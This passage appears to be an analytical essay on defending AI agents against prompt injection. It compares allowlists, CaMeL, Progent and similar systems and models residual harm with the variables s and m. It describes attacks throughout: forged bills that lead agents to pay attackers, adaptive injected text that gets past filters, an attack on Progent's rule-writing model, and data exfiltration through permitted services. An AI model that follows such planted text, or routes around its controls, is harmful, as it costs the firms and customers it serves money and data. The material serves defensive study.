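They also found that task completion depends on what the software does after it refuses a call. On AgentDyn, ending the task at the first refusal lowered task completion by 36.2%, and a general warning lowered it by 10.5%. When the software explained which rule the call had broken and where to find an acceptable value, completion rose by 6.5% compared with no defence. Attack success was close to zero in all three versions, so the explanations didn't help these attackers.

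### When the address comes from a document

Many requests don't name the destination. If an employee asks the agent to pay a bill, the account number is usually on the bill, and a rule that compares it with the user's request has nothing to compare. The systems handle this differently:

| System | An account number that appears only on the bill |
|---|---|
| ScopeGate | Refused unless the operator has already verified the account |
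| CaMeL | Labelled as untrusted, so the policy has to decide |
| AgentCap | Refused if the policy protects the recipient and treats the bill as untrusted |
| Environment Steering | Allowed if the number appears on the bill and a language model finds no sign that someone planted it |

Summers and colleagues' rule stops the agent from paying an account it has invented or found elsewhere, but not one that an attacker wrote on the bill. Whether that payment goes through depends on a language model's judgement, which can be wrong, whereas the comparison with the user's request was exact.

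A forged bill makes that judgement harder because it needn't contain any instructions. It can look exactly like a supplier's usual bill except for the account number, so the language model may fail to detect the forgery, as might a careful employee.

The stricter systems would refuse the forged bill, but they would also refuse a genuine one from a supplier whose account nobody has verified. The firm can reduce this problem by keeping its own table of suppliers and accounts. The agent uses the bill to identify the supplier, and ordinary software looks up the account. A forged bill could then trick the agent into paying the wrong supplier or the wrong amount, but not into paying an account that isn't in the table. Somebody still has to verify each new supplier, preferably by calling a phone number that didn't come from the bill.

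### A refund that satisfies every rule

A call can be harmful even when its tool, recipient and amount are all permitted. Suppose the office firm lets its agent refund up to $50 to the card that paid for the billing program if the customer says the program didn't work. A customer who has used it every day for three weeks writes that it never started and asks for $40 back.

ScopeGate would allow the refund because the tool is in the policy, the card is the customer's own, $40 is below the ceiling, and the firm's software has supplied an idempotency key. AgentCap could issue a token for it because the card number comes from the firm's records and the policy permits the purpose. Under CaMeL, the program would be doing what the firm asked. CaMeL would have no planted instruction to detect, because the false statement comes from someone who is entitled to make a claim.

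The firm can add a rule that compares the customer's claim with the firm's records. If the program reports when customers use it, the software could refuse a refund to anyone who has used it for more than a day. That would catch this customer, but not one who claims that the program printed the wrong totals on paper bills.

The firm would also need a running total of refunds. ScopeGate's ceiling applies to each call separately, so a customer who bought ten licences could make ten false claims of $40. AgentCap can limit a token to one refund, but its conditions for issuing another token don't include the sum of earlier refunds.

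The ceiling at least limits the loss from the remaining false claims. If the firm receives 500 claims a month and 4% are false, it loses at most 20 × $50 = $1,000 a month. Lowering the ceiling to $20 would reduce that to $400, but an employee would have to handle every honest claim above $20 and might not recognise the false ones either.

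## Does a closed set reduce harm or move it?

A list of permitted resources would not prevent a false refund claim, because the claim uses only a tool, a card and an amount that the firm permits. A list can prevent harms that require an unlisted tool or destination, unless an attacker can get the same result with listed resources.

Suppose the office firm could estimate the harm its agent would cause in a year without a list. Let A now be the harm that is possible with the permitted resources alone, and B the harm that needs other resources. Let s be the share of B that attackers, or the agent itself, can redo with permitted resources. Without the list the harm is A + B, and with it the harm is

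A + sB,

so the list prevents (1 − s)B. With A = 10 and B = 90, the result depends heavily on s:

| s | Harm without the list | Harm with the list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 37 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |

Here s is an average over different causes. If 30 of the 90 come from accidents, which nobody tries to repeat, and attackers can redo half of the other 60, then s is one third and the harm falls to 40. The value of s may also rise over time as attackers learn what the list permits.

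Shortening the list helps only if the agent can do little of the same harm through the resources that remain. For example, removing a file-sharing site achieves little if the agent can publish the same files on a code host that is still permitted.

### Two views of s

Supporters of closed sets expect s to be low because a list removes a whole class of action, whatever caused the request. An attacker who knows what is on the list still can't add to it. They have to find a permitted route, get the agent to use it, and accept its capacity, which may be only a few bits.

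*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) supports this view with an example from databases. Attackers used to slip database commands into ordinary text fields. Developers solved this by fixing the structure of each command before adding the user's text, so that the database could not read the text as a command. Better detection of malicious text had not been enough. Natural language has no grammar that separates instructions from data, so the paper concludes that the limit has to be outside the model.

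Critics expect s to be high. Attackers want the customer database or the money, and don't care which service delivers it. A list shows them which services the agent can certainly reach. Many firms use the same default lists, so a route that works against one firm may work against thousands. Permitted services also tend to be general-purpose, like the API that received the stolen files in the Cowork case. In this view, a list mainly stops the attacks that are easiest to write, and helps less once attackers adjust.

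Both sides can accept that a list is effective against an attacker who doesn't adapt. Shavit's figures come from attacks fixed in advance, so they can't settle the disagreement.

### When attackers revise their text

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against an attacker that learns from its results. For each attacker goal, a language model had six rounds to improve the planted text. After each round, it learned only how often the text had worked. The main tests used 389 attack cases in AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel settings.

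Two of the defences only add warnings or markers to the text the agent reads, and four remove suspicious text. The other four restrict what the agent can do. Progent checks tool calls against rules that a language model writes for the task, and DRIFT holds the agent to a planned series of steps. CaMeL checks where each argument came from, and ROPE refuses a call if a sensitive argument came from untrusted text. These are the results with GPT-4o-mini as the agent:

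| Defence | Type | Attack success, fixed and revised text | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 58.6%, 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Reminder | Warns the model | 39.3%, 40.4% | 68.4% |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | 51.7%, 46.8% | 59.6% |
| PromptGuard | Filters text | 54.2%, 49.4% | 63.2% |
| PIGuard | Filters text | 0.0%, 28.0% | 43.9% |
| ProtectAI | Filters text | 7.2%, 15.4% | 47.4% |
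| DataFilter | Filters text | 12.6%, 33.4% | 64.9% |
| Progent | Restricts calls | 8.2%, 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | Restricts calls and judges text | 2.6%, 6.4% | 49.1% |
| CaMeL | Restricts calls | 0.0%, 0.0% | 26.3% |
| ROPE | Restricts calls | 6.4%, 4.4% | 59.6% |

Revised text sometimes did worse than fixed text because Ma and colleagues didn't let the model reuse the texts it started from. A real attacker could use whichever version worked better.

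The filters that had looked strong against fixed text lost much of their protection against revised attacks. PIGuard, for example, caught a blunt instruction hidden in a bill but passed a revised version that looked like ordinary billing information, and the agent paid the attacker. The defences that restrict calls held up much better. Across all five models in the main tests, revised attacks succeeded against them at most 9.0% of the time. The 9.0% was for DRIFT, which relies partly on a language model's judgement of the text.

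The same lead researcher developed ROPE, so its results need independent confirmation. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent, revised attacks got past CaMeL 0.5% of the time, far less often than the most effective attacks in the PACE study. CaMeL also completed a smaller share of tasks than in that study, which suggests its policies were stricter, although the two studies used different attacks and settings.

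The restrictions sometimes made agents much less able to complete ordinary tasks. On the AgentDyn benchmark, GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of these tasks without a defence, 43.3% with ROPE and 6.7% with Progent.

### Why these tests don't measure s

In AutoDojo, the attacker can change the wording but has to keep the same goal. If the goal needs a tool that Progent refuses, better wording usually won't help. But a real attacker could choose another goal that can be achieved with the permitted tools.

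The Progent result fits this explanation. According to ToolFence's sorting, 67 of the 389 AgentDojo cases (17%) need only the tools that the user's task needs. Progent reduced the success rate of revised attacks from 52.4% to 7.7%, which is about 15% of the original rate. This is roughly what would happen if Progent stopped nearly all the attacks that need other tools and hardly any of the rest. The comparison is loose because Progent also checks the arguments of tool calls and some attacks are easier than others.

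An attacker may also be able to add to the list. Some users leave the choice of action to a document, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. With Progent and DeepSeek-v4-Flash, revised text raised the number of successful attacks on such requests from 1 to 5 out of 24. Progent can update its rules while the agent works, so text the agent has read may have influenced those rules. However, the 24 cases come from only four user tasks, and the other models didn't show a similar rise.

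Narisetty and colleagues tested this weakness with an attack designed to make Progent's rule-updating model permit a harmful call. The agent and the rule-updating model were both Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, and the researchers repeated the test three times. Average attack success was 25.8% without a defence, 4.2% with Progent, and 2.6% with Progent when the attack was designed to target it.

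The designed attack may have been weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that wording meant to look harmless to the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to follow the attack's instructions. One of the three settings, Workspace, had no successful attacks even without a defence. In the other two, the average attack success rates were about 39%, 6% and 4%. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and needed about 15 times as many model calls. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which builds products on this kind of defence.

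They didn't test attacks that use only tools the agent is already authorized to use, but they plan to study these next. To measure s directly, a study would give the attacker the list and a broad aim, such as obtaining the customer database, and let it pick any route. Neither study did this, so the measured drops in attack success could be much larger than the drop in harm from an attacker who is free to change goals.

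### A precedent from web browsers

Websites provide much more evidence about lists of permitted hosts. A site can send the browser a Content Security Policy, which restricts, among other things, where a page may load scripts from. The policy is mainly meant to limit cross-site scripting, in which an attacker runs their own code in the site's pages. If a flaw lets the attacker insert text into a page, the browser should still refuse to load a script from the attacker's server. The office agent's allowlist is meant to work similarly when planted text gets into the model's context.

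*CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues, 2016) examined policies in a Google search index of about 106 billion pages. It found 26,011 distinct policies, of which 22,425 were active and were meant to limit scripts. An attacker could get past 94.68% of those.

Most of these failures aren't relevant to s. In 87.63% of the policies that tried to limit scripts, the "unsafe-inline" setting allowed scripts written directly into the page, so an attacker didn't need a permitted host. The 2,437 strict policies, which avoided such openings, are a better test. Of these, 41.65% listed at least one host that an attacker could use to run code, compared with 75.81% of all 26,011 policies.

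The permitted hosts often worked as their owners intended. Some returned scripts that included text from the request, and others offered a popular library that treats parts of a page as instructions. Neither feature is a security flaw in itself, so the owners had no reason to remove it. Of the 15 hosts that sites listed most often, 14 had a feature an attacker could use, although for two of those the attack also required another permissive setting.

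One such host makes s close to 1 for an attacker who can already insert text. If s were 1 for the 41.65% of strict policies with a known unsafe host and 0 for the rest, the average s would be about 0.42. In the example with A = 10 and B = 90, harm would fall from 100 to about 47. The real average could be higher, because the automatic search found only some of the unsafe hosts, or lower, because the study counted what attackers could do rather than what they did.

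Longer lists were much less safe. The median policy had 12 hosts, and Weichselbaum and colleagues could get past 94.8% of policies of that length. They found very short lists still quite safe. A simple calculation shows why length matters so much. If each host is unsafe with probability p, independently of the others, a list of n hosts contains at least one unsafe host with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

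If each host independently has a 22% chance of being unsafe, a list of 12 hosts has about a 95% chance of including at least one unsafe host, and a list of three has about a 53% chance. Real entries aren't independent, because many sites list the same popular hosts, but a list can be unsafe even when most of its entries are harmless.

Removing the best-known routes would have helped very little. Ten hosts were enough to get past 68% of all the distinct policies. If those ten had removed the features that attackers could use, the remaining hosts would still have been enough to get past 66%.

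The comparison with agents has limits. An attacker on a web page usually needs to run only one script, while an attacker who wants an agent's data needs a permitted service that will send it to them. The office agent's list also has only three entries, far fewer than 12, but the default lists of more than 100 entries in some agent products look more like the browser policies that failed.

### What replaced host lists

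Weichselbaum and colleagues concluded that maintaining a secure host list for a complex application isn't feasible in practice. Limiting the list to specific paths doesn't reliably help, because browsers relax the path check when a permitted host redirects the request.

They proposed using nonces instead. A nonce is a random value that the site creates for one response and attaches to each script it wants the browser to run. The browser refuses scripts without this value, which an attacker can't guess. Another setting, "strict-dynamic", lets an approved script load other scripts, so developers don't have to rewrite everything.

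The nonce checks whether the site chose a script, regardless of which host it came from. The proxy that Anthropic added to Cowork similarly checks for the session's own token as well as the destination. Neither check makes the approved activity safe, and under "strict-dynamic" an approved script can pass its permission to a harmful one.

Google's developer site, web.dev, now gives similar advice. It says a policy based on a host list is probably not effective against cross-site scripting, and recommends nonces or hashes.

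Sites have been slow to adopt nonces. In 2016, 0.92% of policies with a rule for scripts used one. The 2025 edition of Web Almanac's *Security*, a survey of the web, found nonces in about 20% of such policies and "strict-dynamic" in about 10%. It also found "unsafe-inline" in 92%, though this overstates the problem because browsers ignore that setting when a policy also has a nonce.

Helme (2026), in *10 Years of Web Security*, found "unsafe-inline" in 46.8% of 170,057 policies, nonces in 24.7% and "strict-dynamic" in 1.6%. The total includes policies with no rule for scripts, so these percentages aren't directly comparable with the Almanac's. Helme's company sells tools for monitoring such policies.

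Helme thinks it is often rational for a site to keep the weak setting, because removing it without knowing every script on every page can break the site. Sometimes the owner can't fix this alone. *Web Execution Bundles* (2025) cites a study by Steffens and colleagues in which 86% of sites could not drop "unsafe-inline" because scripts on their pages added code that needed it.

Lists can also become less secure over time. Roth, Barron and colleagues, in *Complex Security Policy*, studied the past policies of 10,000 highly ranked domains and found that even seemingly secure lists could fail because they contained expired or misspelled domains. A stranger can register such a domain and receive a permission the site's owner never meant to give.

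### When a boundary changes how people behave

Website owners weakened their policies to keep their sites working. People who run agents may instead respond to a boundary by trusting the agent with more. Anthropic writes, "A tight perimeter also means you can relax oversight." The company provides a ready-made container for Claude Code so that the agent can run without a person approving each action.

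A boundary can also encourage people to grant more access. Anthropic says that limiting the possible damage can justify deploying more capable agents, and that a firm can use an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that can change live systems. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier, though improvements in training and safeguards are part of the reason.

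Suppose these responses multiply the remaining harm by m. The harm with the list is then m(A + sB), and the list still reduces total harm only if

m < (A + B) / (A + sB).

In the example, m would have to reach 10 to cancel the gain when s = 0, but only 2.7 when s = 0.3. When s = 1, any increase in m makes the firm worse off than without the list.

Less supervision alone can cancel the list's gain only if the earlier supervision worked well. If people had been stopping a share c of harmful actions, and stop none after the firm adds the list, then m = 1/(1 − c). For m to reach 2.7, they must have been stopping about 63% of harmful actions. That seems unlikely for users who approved about 93% of prompts, although nobody knows how many of those were harmful. If they had stopped only 20%, m would be 1.25 and the list would still reduce the harm from 100 to about 46.

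Greater access is more worrying because it has no such ceiling. If the firm runs three times as many tasks because each one seems safer, the total harm at s = 0.3 is 3 × 37 = 111, which is more than the original 100. The firm may consider that a good result because it gets three times as much work done with 63% less harm per task, but a customer whose data leaks cares about the total harm.

Giving the agent more sensitive data could be worse, because it increases the harm possible through resources already on the list. If the firm connects its customer database because the agent now has a sandbox, and A rises from 10 to 80 while the number of tasks stays the same, total harm at s = 0.3 is 80 + 27 = 107.

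A boundary can also unintentionally reduce supervision. The security software that companies use to monitor employees' computers couldn't inspect activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, which appeared as a single opaque process. Anthropic now lets administrators export logs afterwards, but says this isn't the same as live monitoring. An attack that uses permitted services might therefore go unnoticed for longer inside the boundary than outside it.

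The available measurements don't give a value for m. Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users but also interrupted the agent more often, so they may supervise differently without supervising less. Because the comparison is between new and experienced users, it can't show the sandbox's effect.

A firm could collect better evidence by introducing the list for some teams before others. It could record what data and tools each team connects to its agents, and occasionally have an agent attempt a harmless action that looks dangerous. If teams with the list stop fewer of these attempts or connect much more sensitive data than the other teams, the firm could roughly estimate how much of the list's benefit it is losing.
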